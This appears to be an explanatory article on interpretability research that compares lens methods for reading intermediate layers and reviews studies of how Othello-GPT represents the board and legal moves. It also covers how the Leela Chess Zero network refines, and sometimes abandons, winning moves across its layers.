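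Gurnee and colleagues chose that question, along with five others, to illustrate the weaknesses of the older lenses. Their broader test used six sets of prompts in which the model has to compute a known intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. They checked how highly each lens ranked this concept. The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two, and the tuned lens came last. On two sets the tuned lens recovered almost nothing. The next token in those sets was a period or a line break, so training the lens to predict the next token favored punctuation and line breaks over the intermediate concept.

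Gurnee and colleagues also erased concepts' directions from the model's activations. In prompts that require several reasoning steps, erasing the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate concept changed the output about twice as much as erasing the logit lens's or tuned lens's direction. They also swapped one concept for another, such as one planet for a different one. In models of three sizes, the answer changed to match the new concept more often when they used the Jacobian lens's directions.

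The tuned lens has lower perplexity than the logit lens in early layers, but in the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5, nearly all of this advantage came from the constant vector b(i), and the learned matrix was close to the identity. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the lens was not using the input at these depths. A constant can capture how common each token is, but it is the same for every text, so low perplexity in these layers is weak evidence that the model has begun to predict. In Othello-GPT, a constant could similarly capture which squares are most often legal.

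The tests of intermediate concepts favour the Jacobian lens, which was designed to find them. The tuned lens is meant to match the final prediction, and it did this best of the three at every depth. The Jacobian lens did worst on this measure through most of the network, behind even the uncorrected logit lens. It also has directions only for concepts that are single tokens, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the network. None of these lenses could show Othello-GPT's board, because the model's vocabulary consists of 60 moves and contains no token for "D4 is YOURS".

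### Information that the logit lens misses

Other comparisons from 2026 suggest that a poor logit-lens reading is weak evidence that a layer lacks information. In *LATENTLENS*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) studied 15 models that use a language model to process images. They collected the vectors of words in about three million captions from several layers, then described each image patch using the closest matches to its vector. An AI judge found a fitting description for 68% of the patches on average, compared with 24% for the logit lens.

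Even at the input, the image patches' vectors most resembled word vectors from the middle layers, around layers 8 to 16, which helps explain why the unembedding works poorly on them. But the gap overstates the problem for Othello-GPT, because the language models weren't trained to predict the next token from an image patch, while Othello-GPT predicts a move at every position.

Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, asked three image-and-language models whether a certain object was in a picture. Linear probes on the residual stream recovered nearly everything about the scene, including the colours and number of objects that the question did not mention. The final scores of "yes" and "no" mostly contained information that affected the answer, such as how blurred the picture was. Probes given more of the final scores could also recover unmentioned properties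 of the object, such as its material. Final scores can therefore contain information irrelevant to the answer, and so may the scores that a lens computes from an earlier layer.

A layer's top reading can also differ from the layer's effect on the output. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example using activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another to see how the output changes. In a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the logit lens's top reading for the word "Tower" at layer 20 was "France", and "Paris" came third. Copying that activation into a prompt about the city where the Colosseum stands changed the model's answer from "Rome" to "Paris".

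### An experiment for Othello-GPT

Researchers could start by training a tuned lens for every layer of Othello-GPT and measuring how much probability it gives to illegal moves. This would help show whether the information improves from layer to layer or only its format changes. Checking only whether the top move is legal would be too lenient. If only the format changes, the tuned lens should already be accurate at layers where the logit lens still makes many errors. If the information improves, the errors of both lenses should fall together.

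The trained lens needs a control because, in this network, it can compute much of the prediction itself. With only 60 outputs, U A(i) can be practically any linear map from the 512 numbers to the moves, so the tuned lens is almost the same as a linear probe for legal moves. In a language model, the vocabulary is much larger than the residual stream, so the fixed unembedding restricts the lens far more. A suitable control is a linear map trained to predict legal moves from the true board, without any activations. It measures how well a lens could predict legal moves from a perfect board alone.

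No linear map can make this prediction perfectly. Take four boards on which D3 can enclose discs only down its column, through D4 to D5, or along its row, through C3 to B3:

| Board | D4 | D5 | C3 | B3 | D3 is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | YOURS | MINE | EMPTY | EMPTY | legal |
| 2 | MINE | YOURS | YOURS | MINE | legal |
| 3 | YOURS | YOURS | YOURS | EMPTY | illegal |
| 4 | MINE | MINE | EMPTY | MINE | illegal |

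Every square has the same two states on boards 1 and 2 as on boards 3 and 4. A linear score adds one number for each square's state, so its total over the two legal boards equals its total over the two illegal ones. The score therefore cannot be above a threshold on both legal boards and below it on both illegal ones. If the trained lens predicts legal moves better from some layer than the control does from the true board, that layer must contain more than a linear code for the board, most likely the results of checking which moves are legal.

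An intervention could test whether the network uses those results. Researchers would pair two positions with the same move number, where D3 is legal in only one. Copying the whole vector between them would also carry over the board, so they should copy only the component along the lens's direction for D3, after removing that direction's components along the board probe's directions. If the layer already represents "D3 is legal" in a form that later blocks use, the final score of D3 should change, and moves that depend on the same discs should keep their scores.

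If the early layers have this information in another format, the intervention should work at layers where the logit lens still often gives illegal moves. If the network computes legality late, the intervention should have little effect until about block 6, where the logit-lens errors begin to fall faster. After the edit, later blocks whose outputs push the score of D3 back towards its old value are probably checking the move against the board again, while blocks that leave the new score in place are using the earlier layer's result.

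## Whether the moves are computed from the board

In the simplest account of Othello-GPT, the earlier blocks work out the board and the later blocks derive the legal moves from it. If so, the correct board should appear at an earlier layer than the correct moves, and editing the network's representation of the board should change the moves to match. Nanda and colleagues tested both predictions. The edits worked very well, but in the second half of the game the correct moves often appeared before the correct board.

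### Which appears first

For each position, Nanda and colleagues found the earliest layer at which the linear probes classified all 64 squares correctly, and the earliest layer at which the unembedding gave every legal move a higher logit than every illegal one. After "C4, C3", for example, the top four moves must be C2, D3, E6 and F5, in any order. This condition is much stricter than requiring only the top move to be legal.

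In the first few moves of a game, the board and the moves are sometimes both correct at the first layer. We can't conclude much from this, because the network may have memorized the few possible openings. From about move 30, the moves sometimes appear at an earlier layer than the board, and this becomes more common towards the end of the game.

Requiring all 64 squares to be right biases the test toward finding that the moves come first, since one wrong square delays the board even if no legal move depends on it. Nanda and colleagues therefore repeated the test with two looser criteria. One required only 90% of the squares to be right, and the other required only a "minimum set", the squares that make each legal move playable. The moves still came first in many late positions.

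The 90% criterion allows six wrong squares, which is more lenient early in the game than late. After move 10 there are 14 discs on the board, and the network identifies the 50 empty squares almost at once, so it could get the colour of six of the 14 discs wrong and still pass. After move 50 there are 54 discs, and six errors are only one in nine. The criterion gets harder as the board fills up, which by itself makes late positions pass at a later layer. The 64-square criterion has the same problem.

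The minimum set avoids most of this problem, and it even favours the board by leaving out squares needed to rule out illegal moves. After "C4, C3", the network also has to rule out E3, which is illegal because C5, at the other end of the diagonal through D4, does not hold a black disc. But C5 is not in the minimum set, because no legal move depends on it. If the moves still come before the board under this criterion, the strictness of the board test is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

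The test for the moves is lenient in that it supplies the number of legal moves, N, so the network only has to rank the legal moves above the others. This ranking gets easier late in the game. If four squares are empty and all four are legal, the network only has to find the empty squares to get the list right. But at move 30 there are still 30 empty squares, so this cannot explain why the effect begins there.

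Comparing the two readouts can make the board seem to appear earlier relative to the moves than it does, because the probes adapt to each layer's code while the unembedding may detect the moves late. This bias does not help the two-step account, and neither does the uncertainty about layer labels in the probe results. If the labels are one block apart in this test too, the reported layer for the board is one block too early.

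### Editing one square

Timing shows when researchers can recover the board, but not whether the network uses it. Li and colleagues tested this by changing the activations until their nonlinear probe reported a board B′ that differed from the real one in a single square. Each step of the edit is

h′ = h − α ∂L(p(h), B′)/∂h

Here L is the probe's loss with B′ treated as the correct board, and α is the step size. The procedure changes the activations and keeps the probe's weights fixed, the reverse of training a probe. The team edited only the vector at the latest move. They also tried penalizing changes to the other 63 squares, but this did not clearly help.

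Nanda and colleagues replaced the repeated steps with one addition:

h′ = h + α w

The vector w contains the linear probe's weights for the new label. Adding the MINE vector for D4 turns D4 from YOURS to MINE, and adding the EMPTY vector for D4 erases the disc.

Suppose the edit changes D4 to MINE after the moves C4 and C3, when Black is to move. D3 becomes illegal because D4 is no longer a white disc that Black could enclose. B2 and F6 become legal because, with a black disc on D4, B2 would enclose C3 and F6 would enclose E5. The legal moves on the edited board are B2, C2, E6, F5 and F6. The network cannot have memorized these moves, because White's move at C3 has to flip D4 and so no legal game leads to this board.

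The researchers score an edit by taking the network's top N moves, where N is the number of legal moves on the edited board, and counting the illegal moves on this list and the legal moves missing from it. If the edit of D4 failed and the top five were C2, D3, E6, F5 and E3, the list would include two illegal moves (D3 and E3) and omit two legal ones (B2 and F6), for a total of four errors. The total is always even because the list has as many entries as there are legal moves, so each illegal move on it takes the place of a legal one.

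| Edit | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc, gradient steps | 2.723 | 0.12 |
| Flip a disc, vector addition | 2.723 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc, gradient steps | 2.73 | 0.11 |
| Erase a disc, vector addition | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Vector addition, after move 30 | 1.988 | 0.112 |
| Remove FLIPPED from a disc | 1.686 | 0.486 |

These figures are from Nanda and colleagues, who used 1,000 test cases. Any case with an error has at least two, so at most 5% of the flips and 1% of the erasures by vector addition gave a wrong list. Vector addition worked at least as well as the gradient steps, which supports the idea that the network uses the linear directions. Li and colleagues' original experiments also compared 1,000 reachable boards with 1,000 unreachable ones. The average number of errors fell from 2.68 to 0.12 on the reachable boards and from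 2.59 to 0.06 on the unreachable ones.

The effect of an edit depends on the other discs, as it would if the network applied the rules rather than just raising or lowering the scores of nearby moves. Li and colleagues edited each square in turn and recorded how the probability of the top move changed. The squares with a large effect were almost always those that made the move legal. When a move enclosed several discs in a line, only the disc next to the move had a large effect, which matches the rules. For example, if D4 and D5 are YOURS and D6 is MINE, turning D5 to MINE leaves D3 legal, because D3 and D5 still enclose D4. Turning D4 to MINE makes D3 illegal along that column.

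The error count depends only on how the moves are ranked, so it can miss a partial effect. In an early version of the vector edit, the newly legal moves received much lower probabilities than the moves that had been legal before. An edit can therefore produce no errors while some of the network's computation is still based on the old board.

The FLIPPED result is harder to interpret. Nanda and colleagues chose a disc that the latest move had flipped, subtracted its FLIPPED vector, and compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on a board where the disc had kept its old colour. The subtraction removed 71% of the errors, so the direction affects the predicted moves. But the opponent made the latest move, so the flipped disc also counts as YOURS. If the FLIPPED and YOURS vectors partly overlap, subtracting one also weakens the other. Repeating the edit with this overlap removed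 would show whether the network uses FLIPPED itself to update the board.

### Why one layer is often not enough

Li and colleagues got the best results when they edited five layers in succession, starting after the fourth block. In one of their examples, they changed the colour of the disc on C4 after the fifth block, and the sixth block changed it back. After they repeated the edit at later layers, the network stopped restoring the original colour.

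One reason is that the edit changes only the vector at the latest move. The vectors at earlier moves still contain information about the real board, and attention heads in later blocks can copy it. Nanda and colleagues also found that they had to edit enough layers for the intervention to work, and suggest that information from earlier layers may remain in the residual stream. They mention self-repair as another possibility, in which later components of a network change their behaviour to compensate for an intervention. Researchers had already observed this in language models and named it the Hydra effect.

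Self-repair would be evidence for iterative refinement, because a later block would be responding to an error in the current estimate. The C4 example does not establish self-repair, because the sixth block may add the same evidence for the correct colour with or without the edit, and that evidence may be enough to outweigh the edit. Li and colleagues show the probe's answers before and after the edits, which fit either explanation. Telling them apart would require comparing the block's outputs with and without the edit, as with deleted blocks in image classifiers.

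The repair probably doesn't come from a second copy of the board in the same vector. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, trained a probe near the end of the network that got 99.4% of squares right. They then erased the directions the probe used for each square and trained a new probe, which got 33%. They describe this as chance for three labels. Always answering EMPTY would do better on ordinary boards, so the figure presumably gives the three labels equal weight. The result rules out a second linear copy at that layer, but not a nonlinear copy or information at other positions in the sequence.

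The effect of an edit also depends on which layers it changes. Li and colleagues suggest that edits in the first few layers do harm because the model's representation of the board is still unreliable there, and that edits in only the last layers leave too little computation to derive new moves. *MetaOthello* (2026) applies the vector edit at all eight layers at once, and warns that this maximizes the edit's strength but may change too much.

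Hazineh and colleagues edited one layer at a time. They gave the network one of two possible next moves and changed the activations so that the probe decoded the board that the other move would have produced. They measured how closely the network's scores matched the ones it gives after that other move, averaging over 50 games. Single edits worked mostly in the middle layers and early in the game. They had almost no effect in the last two layers, although the probe was most accurate there. This fits the two-step account, because the network should already have derived most of the moves by then.

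Because the effect was weak in late games, Hazineh and colleagues suggested that the network may rely on "surface statistics" there, meaning correlations between moves that it can use without tracking the board. The low error of 0.112 after move 30 is evidence against a complete switch to such statistics. Their edit was also harder to carry out, because the two moves can lead to boards that differ in many squares, and the token of the move actually played remains in the input, where later blocks can still use it.

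### Several circuits or a rough first answer

Nanda and colleagues propose two explanations for why some moves appear in earlier layers than the board state. The first is that the network has several circuits, or groups of components, and each circuit computes legal moves differently. A simpler circuit for the endgame might combine EMPTY with features such as whether a square is on the edge or surrounded by the player's own discs.

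Such shortcuts can be accurate when the board is nearly full. Suppose H8 is empty, G8 is YOURS, and the other six squares of the row all hold discs. H8 is legal unless those six are all YOURS. If each were equally likely to be either colour, independently of the others, all six would be YOURS in only one case in 64. A network could therefore do well by checking only the three neighbours of H8. Real discs are not independent, so the shortcut would fail more often. It would fail much more often earlier in the game, because the row usually has gaps.

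In the second explanation, early layers use simple rules to make a first prediction, and later layers refine it using the board. This is iterative refinement of the predicted moves, although the first prediction and its correction come from different kinds of information.

The endgame edits rule out the strongest version of the first explanation, in which the network does not use the board late in the game. At most 5.6% of those edits gave a wrong list of moves. Even if the moves had come first in 30% of the tested positions, the edits would still have worked in at least 81% of those positions. But weaker versions of the first explanation also let the board influence the final moves, as the second does, so the result does not decide between the two.

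A more selective edit, which changes the model's representation of the board only after the layer at which the correct moves first appear, might show whether the moves are computed from the board. If later blocks derive the moves from the board again, the new legal moves should replace the old ones. If a separate circuit has already computed the moves, the old ones should keep high probabilities. The edit would have to cover several layers, for the reasons above, and the results would need to be compared with those from positions where the board appears before the correct moves.

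It is also unclear why the network's board becomes less accurate late in the game. The network may not need a complete board by then, or it may rely on shortcuts because it cannot compute one. Cao and colleagues found that the total probability of illegal moves rises during the game and reaches 7.1% at move 58. This fits the second possibility slightly better, since the moves should stay accurate if a shortcut made the board unnecessary. Forfeited turns complicate the comparison, because the list of moves does not mark them.

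### Rules in individual neurons

A 2024 study examined what the individual components of Othello-GPT compute. The researchers' best guess was that the network has learned a "bag of heuristics", many independent rules that each deal with a small part of the board. They could not rule out that it also contains a single compact algorithm.

Their main example is neuron 421 in the second block, which the working note *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* describes in detail. The neuron activates when the latest move is A4 and both B4 and C4 hold discs. It pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards YOURS. This is often right, because the opponent has just played A4 and may have captured the discs beside it. But the update does not depend on the discs' colours. If B4, C4 and D4 were all MINE and E4 was empty, the move captured nothing in that row, and all three updates are wrong.

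The team also traced how the network checks whether B4 holds a disc. Neuron 377, in the first block, inhibits neuron 421. If a player has already played B4, three attention heads inhibit neuron 377, which allows neuron 421 to activate. The rule applies only to these squares, not to the same pattern elsewhere on the board.

The claim that the whole board comes from rules like this is an extrapolation. The note on neuron 421 presents it as a hypothesis and leaves verification for later.

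The evidence about legal moves covers many more neurons. Counting every direction and every possible number of captured discs, 17 patterns of discs can make a move at D3 legal, and the whole board has 1,036 such patterns. The team found 610 neurons that were each active almost exactly when one of a group of patterns was present, with an F1 score above 0.99 on 60,000 positions. At this threshold, neurons in blocks 5 to 7 that each responded to patterns for a single move covered 75.2% of all patterns. Lowering the threshold to 0.9 and including neurons that responded to patterns for several moves raised coverage to 90.6%.

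Ablating these neurons showed that the network uses them, though each has only a small effect. In blocks 4 to 7, removing one lowered the probability of its move by 1.5% on average and barely changed the other moves. In the last block, removing a neuron instead raised its move's probability by 15% on average. The last block may be evening out the probabilities, since the best prediction for random games gives every legal move the same chance. Evening them out corrects the prediction without adding information about which moves are legal.

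### Testing the rules with controls

Singh and colleagues, a team that includes two researchers from the 2024 study, automated the search for rules. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree, a chain of up to four yes-or-no questions that predicts how active the neuron is. The questions could be about the state of any square, the latest move, or the discs it flipped. In the sixth block, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of 2,048 neurons. The remaining neurons may follow longer rules or work in groups.

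They then replaced the neurons that the trees described well with the trees, and the network still predicted legal moves accurately. Removing these neurons instead sharply reduced performance, most of all in blocks 6 and 7. This is good evidence that late neurons derive moves from the current board, because the trees receive no information about the game's history beyond that board. This conclusion also fits the logit-lens results, in which the errors start to fall faster at block 6.

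A more precise test used two patterns for each move, one diagonal and one along a row or column. Singh and colleagues switched off the neurons for one pattern and compared positions where that pattern made the move legal with control positions where the other pattern did. The table gives results for the 48 squares outside the central 4-by-4 area, where the neurons are easier to separate.

| Effect on the move | Ablated pattern present | Control pattern present |
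|---|---|---|
| Average fall in probability | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Fell below 10% of its original probability | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Fell below 1% of its original probability | 7.7% | 0.76% |

The neurons are somewhat specific to their own pattern, by a factor of two to ten depending on the measure. In about two thirds of cases, the move kept more than a tenth of its original probability even without the neurons for its pattern. Singh and colleagues infer that other mechanisms also contribute to the prediction. This supports the idea of several circuits, although they could all be using the same board.

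### Rising and falling estimates

The 2024 study also followed individual squares through the layers. Over the first five blocks, the probe's confidence in a square's state often rose, fell and rose again. The board was mostly settled around block 6, and the network chose the legal moves mainly in the last two blocks, with no sharp boundary between these phases. At intermediate layers, the unembedding already gave illegal squares next to existing discs higher scores than other illegal squares. A neighbouring disc is necessary but not sufficient for a legal move, so this looks like the kind of rough first rule that the second explanation assumes.

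Some of the rises and falls may come from the measurement. The team applied one probe from a late layer to every earlier layer, so a change in how the network encodes its estimate could look like a change in the estimate itself. Using a separate probe for each layer would reduce this problem. But neuron 421 is an independent reason to expect wrong intermediate updates, and the team found that later layers usually reached the right answer after this neuron made a mistake.

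Transformers also have a structural reason to work with rough estimates. The board at an earlier move is complete only in the later blocks, and the early blocks at the current move can't read those blocks' output, so they have to use unfinished boards.

He, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, traced an example in a smaller, six-layer Othello network. At one move, an attention sublayer combined information about the board from three sources: the same player's previous move; the opponent's last move, with MINE and YOURS exchanged; and the current position, which had already identified a newly flipped disc. The researchers conjecture that attention also copies outdated states from earlier moves, which newer information usually outweighs. This would produce temporary errors at individual squares.

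All of this is consistent with the steady rise in average probe accuracy. Suppose each block adds one vote on a disc's colour, and each vote is right three times out of four, independently of the others. The majority is right for 75% of discs after one block, 84% after three, 90% after five and 93% after seven. The average rises steadily even though every block moves the estimates for a quarter of the discs in the wrong direction.

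No block in this example responds to the errors of earlier blocks, so the improvement comes from averaging, as in the ensemble view of Veit and colleagues. Neuron 421 is similar, because its rule depends on the latest move and on which squares hold discs, but not on the current estimate of the discs' colours. The 2024 team likewise cautioned that when two rules act in parallel, it is not quite accurate to say that one corrects the other.

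## Layer-by-layer move choice in chess and Go networks

Othello-GPT learned from random games, so it had to predict which moves are legal but not which are good. Chess and Go networks have to choose a good move, which may depend on what happens several moves later. If every layer refines the previous layer's prediction, a network should play weakly when only its first few layers are used, and better with each layer added. Its move probabilities should also shift step by step toward the final choice.

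Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found that the first expectation holds in Leela Chess Zero and the second mostly fails. Leela is an open-source chess program that, like AlphaZero, combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. They studied the network without the search. The network is a 15-layer transformer with a policy head that assigns a probability to each legal move and a value head that estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss.

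Leela's input contains the current board and the seven positions before it, so the network doesn't have to infer the board from a list of moves. Chess language models trained on lists of moves, such as the one Karvonen probed for a representation of the board in 2024, are more similar to Othello-GPT than Leela is.

### Reading a move from 64 squares

Leela keeps a vector of 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares. The policy head passes each vector through a small shared network and then computes two new vectors from it, one for the square as the start of a move and one for the square as its destination. Leaving aside pawn promotions, the score of a move from square s to square t is

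score(s → t) = source(s) · target(t)

The program discards illegal moves before the softmax, so reading a layer this way shows only how it ranks the legal ones. Each move's score also depends on just two squares, so if a layer stores something important about the position on a third square, the policy head can't use it for that move until a later layer copies it to one of those two.

The standard logit lens assumes that the network leaves its running total alone until the end. Leela normalises the total after every addition:

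m(i) = norm(α h(i) + Att(h(i)))

h(i+1) = norm(α m(i) + MLP(m(i)))

The constant α is about 2.34 and makes training more stable. Each normalisation step rescales everything that earlier layers added, so the final vector is not a plain sum of the layers' outputs.

Applying the standard lens amounts to deleting the later layers. Sandmann and colleagues adapted this idea by setting the outputs of all later attention and feed-forward sublayers to zero. They kept the normalisations and their learned scales but dropped the learned shifts, which act like constants added by the deleted layers. They then applied the policy head to all 64 resulting vectors.

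When nothing is added to the vector, normalisation cancels α, because multiplying a vector by 2.34 also multiplies its standard deviation by 2.34. The learned scales still change the relative sizes of the vector's entries. If one entry's scale is half that of the others in each of the next six normalisations, that entry shrinks to 1/64 of its original size relative to the others, ignoring the subtraction of the average. The policy head was trained on vectors that have gone through all these steps, so leaving them out would give it entries in the wrong proportions.

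### Playing strength at each layer

Sandmann and colleagues turned the input and each layer into separate chess players that always choose their top move. Each pair of players played 400 games, with each player taking each side once from 200 standard openings. The results give Elo ratings, where a lead of d points corresponds to an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), or about 76% for a 200-point lead. The layers are numbered 0 to 14, so layer 13 is the second to last.

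| Moves read after | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Input | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 2 | 730 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 8 | 1030 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Layer 14 (full network) | 2268 |

The rating rises at every layer, but unevenly. Sandmann and colleagues distinguish three phases. The rating rises by 642 points in the early phase (from the input to layer 5), by only 89 in the middle phase (layers 6 to 10), and by 1,186 in the late phase (the last four layers, starting at layer 11). The last layer alone adds 598 points, enough for the full network to score about 97% against a version without it. Othello-GPT's illegal top moves also disappeared fastest in its last three blocks.

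Some playing ability is already present in the input. Before the first layer, each square's vector includes a list of the squares that some chess piece could reach from it in one move. This is much more information than Othello-GPT gets from the random token vectors it starts with.

The order was nearly the same when the players instead drew their moves at random according to the probabilities, with small reversals in the middle (layer 5 came out slightly above layer 6, and layer 7 above layer 8). The layers also played on the website Lichess, where ratings in blitz, a fast form of chess, rose from 545 for the input to 2,099 for the full network. The layers could play only against other bots, few of which were weak, so the ratings of the early layers are less reliable.

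### Rankings that change until late

A rising rating does not mean that the layers are converging on the same move. To check this, Sandmann and colleagues took 10,000 positions from games between chess programs and compared each layer's ranking of the moves with the final ranking. They used Kendall's τ, which counts the pairs of moves that two rankings put in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

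If the final ranking is A, B, C and a layer's ranking is C, A, B, only A and B are in the same order in both, and the other two pairs are reversed, so τ = (1 − 2)/3 ≈ −0.33. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated ones give about 0.

The median τ was negative in the early layers and stayed low until around layer 12, where it rose sharply. Restricting the comparison to moves that ranked in the top five at some layer gave nearly the same result, so reordering among low-ranked moves does not explain the pattern. The first version of the paper also includes the same measurement on the GPT-2 language models, where the correlation rose almost linearly.

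The median entropy of the move probabilities, −Σ p log p, barely changed with depth. Entropy is high when the probability is spread over many moves and low when one move has nearly all of it, so it should fall if later layers mainly concentrate probability on the moves that earlier layers ranked highest. It stays the same if a layer only reassigns the probabilities, for example by giving the same values of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three moves in a different order. Leela's layers seem to do more reassigning than concentrating, at least in typical positions. In a few positions, the probabilities are nearly final from early on.

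In one puzzle that the full network solves, the top move changes several times across the layers. The solution is a knight sacrifice on g3 that leads to mate. It first becomes the top move at layer 6, with a probability of 27%. At layers 9 and 10 a queen check on g1 overtakes it, although this check loses the queen. The knight sacrifice returns to the top at layer 11, falls behind a rook move at layer 12, and finishes on top with a probability of 88%.

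The rating can rise steadily even if the rankings don't approach the final one, because a player can gain rating points by giving away its queen less often, without choosing the moves a much stronger player would choose. Playing strength is also an average over many positions, and a layer may make the choice worse in any one of them.

### Future moves on other squares

Earlier experiments on Leela suggest what the layers in the flat middle phase do other than improve the ranking of moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for signs that the network represents moves later in the game. In one of their puzzles, White plays a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White mates with a rook on h4. They count each side's turn as one move, so the rook move is the third. The policy head scores the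 knight move from the knight's starting square and g6, so information about the rook on h4 has to reach one of those two squares to affect the score.

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a smaller network did not. For each puzzle, they chose a slightly altered board that had a large effect on Leela's move but little effect on the smaller network's. They copied one square's vector at one layer from the altered run into the original run. At layer 10, doing this for the destination square of the third move lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the other squares, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, averaged 0.55.

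After layer 12, the destination of the first move matters most. One attention head in that layer, L12H12, often copies information from the third move's destination to the first move's. The head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention entries, one for each pair of squares. Zeroing only the entry for those two squares lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Zeroing the other 4,095 together had a much smaller effect. A probe could predict the third move with 92% accuracy.

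Sandmann and colleagues use this result to explain the jump in playing strength at layer 12. They suggest that the middle layers build features about future moves on other squares, and the late layers move those features to the squares where the policy head can use them. In that case, the layers are mostly computing new features, although the lens shows what looks like a pause followed by rapid refinement.

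It is less clear how far this explanation extends beyond the selected puzzles. In 83% of them, compared with 47% of the original collection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, sorted puzzles by which moves share a destination and found that L12H12 matters most when the first move and the reply do. When the first three moves all landed on different squares, no single head had a strong effect.

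Cruz also traced the look-ahead further, to the fifth move and weakly to the seventh. Probe accuracy for these moves rises through the layers, which alone would fit gradual refinement of an estimate, but it drops sharply at the last layer. Cruz attributes the drop to the network building up these features and then discarding them, because the output needs only the next move.

### Puzzles solved and then lost

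Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle forgotten if some intermediate layer's top choice is the correct first move but the full network's is not. From the 900,000 Lichess puzzles, they selected forgotten puzzles with solutions at least three moves long. To find difficult puzzles with forced replies, they required a weaker network to give the first move less than 5% probability and the opponent's reply more than 70%. They also required the full network to give each of the player's later moves more than 50%, so that it could at least follow the solution after the first move was played.

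This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles, and the same filters gave 23,601 puzzles that the full network solved. In 98.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution starts with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, where a sacrifice means the player's material falls below its starting value during the solution. In 68.3%, the full network plays a quiet move instead.

The table shows one example, with probabilities in percent. The only winning move is Qxf1+, in which the queen captures on f1 with check.

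| Move | Layer 0 | Layer 6 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Full network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qxf1+ (wins) | 45.7 | 47.9 | 60.3 | 88.3 | 30.6 | 5.8 |
| Qxh2+ (loses) | 23.8 | 31.0 | 23.3 | 3.3 | 3.1 | 0.2 |
| Qxg3+ (loses) | 15.0 | 12.3 | 6.3 | 2.3 | 11.0 | 0.2 |
| Qc8 (loses) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.4 | 37.0 |
| Qd7 (loses) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 7.4 | 24.7 |

The correct move already ranks first after one layer, but only because a crude preference for queen captures happens to include it. At layer 0, four such captures share 98% of the probability, and the other three lose the queen for little in return. Layer 12 gives better evidence of calculation, because the probability of Qxf1+ rises there while the tempting alternative Qxh2+ nearly disappears. By layer 14, quiet queen moves dominate.

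In another, less dramatic case, the probability of a queen sacrifice falls from 57.0% at layer 13 to 36.0% at the final layer, and the network plays a pawn move with 36.1%. This puzzle also counts as forgotten, although a tiny change in the scores would have made it a success.

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead tests on forgotten puzzles. In 85.9% of the puzzles they could test, altering the third move's destination square lowered the correct move's score more than the same edit did on 95% of random squares. In the example above, cutting the one entry in L12H12 lowered the correct move's final probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. A probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

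These results show that information about later moves still affects the output, but not that the intermediate layer used this information to find its solution. To test that, the team also cut the attention entry and read the top move at layer 13. They used 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the correct move still ranked first at that layer.

| Cut | Correct move no longer on top at layer 13 |
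|---|---|
| The look-ahead entry in L12H12 | 29.9% |
| All 4,095 other entries in L12H12 | 9.8% |
| The other entry with the most attention in L12H12 | 5.8% |
| The look-ahead entries in L12H12 and L13H3 | 44.4% |
| The other entry with the most attention in each of the two heads | 7.5% |

For a good share of these puzzles, then, the solution at layer 13 depends on look-ahead. For the rest, the evidence doesn't settle whether it does. The information may take other routes, as Sandmann and colleagues point out, or the layer may favour the right move for simpler reasons, as layer 0 did in the example.

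### Steering the network away from caution

Why would the last layers abandon a winning move? Sandmann and colleagues propose that they apply learned preferences for safe play. To measure such preferences, they used the hand-written evaluation terms of Stockfish 8, an older chess program, such as the safety of one's own king. For every legal move m they computed the change Δc(m) in a term c, and averaged it with the layer's move probabilities p(m):

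preference for c = Σ p(m) Δc(m)

Suppose a sacrifice lowers king safety by 0.4 and a quiet move raises it by 0.2. A layer's preference for king safety is the average of these changes, weighted by the probability it gives each move. A layer that gives the sacrifice 0.7 and the quiet move 0.3 has a preference of −0.22, and one that gives them 0.2 and 0.8 has a preference of +0.08. Over 10,000 ordinary positions, the early and middle layers favoured moves that threatened the opponent and exposed the enemy king. The late layers increasingly favoured moves that kept their own king safe and reduced the opponent's threats.

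The team then edited the vectors to push against this caution. They calculated the direction v, of length 1, in which a small change raises the full network's preference for a given term fastest on average, and added a multiple of it at all 64 squares:

h′ = h + α · (average length of h) · v

The best result came from reducing the network's sensitivity to the opponent's threats at layer 13, with the edit strength α set to −0.5. In a set of 10,000 general puzzles, the share solved rose from 88.6% to 92.4% among those not used to choose the strength. Over the whole set, the edited network solved 519 puzzles that the original had failed and failed 129 that the original had solved. It also solved 71.7% of the separate collection of forgotten puzzles.

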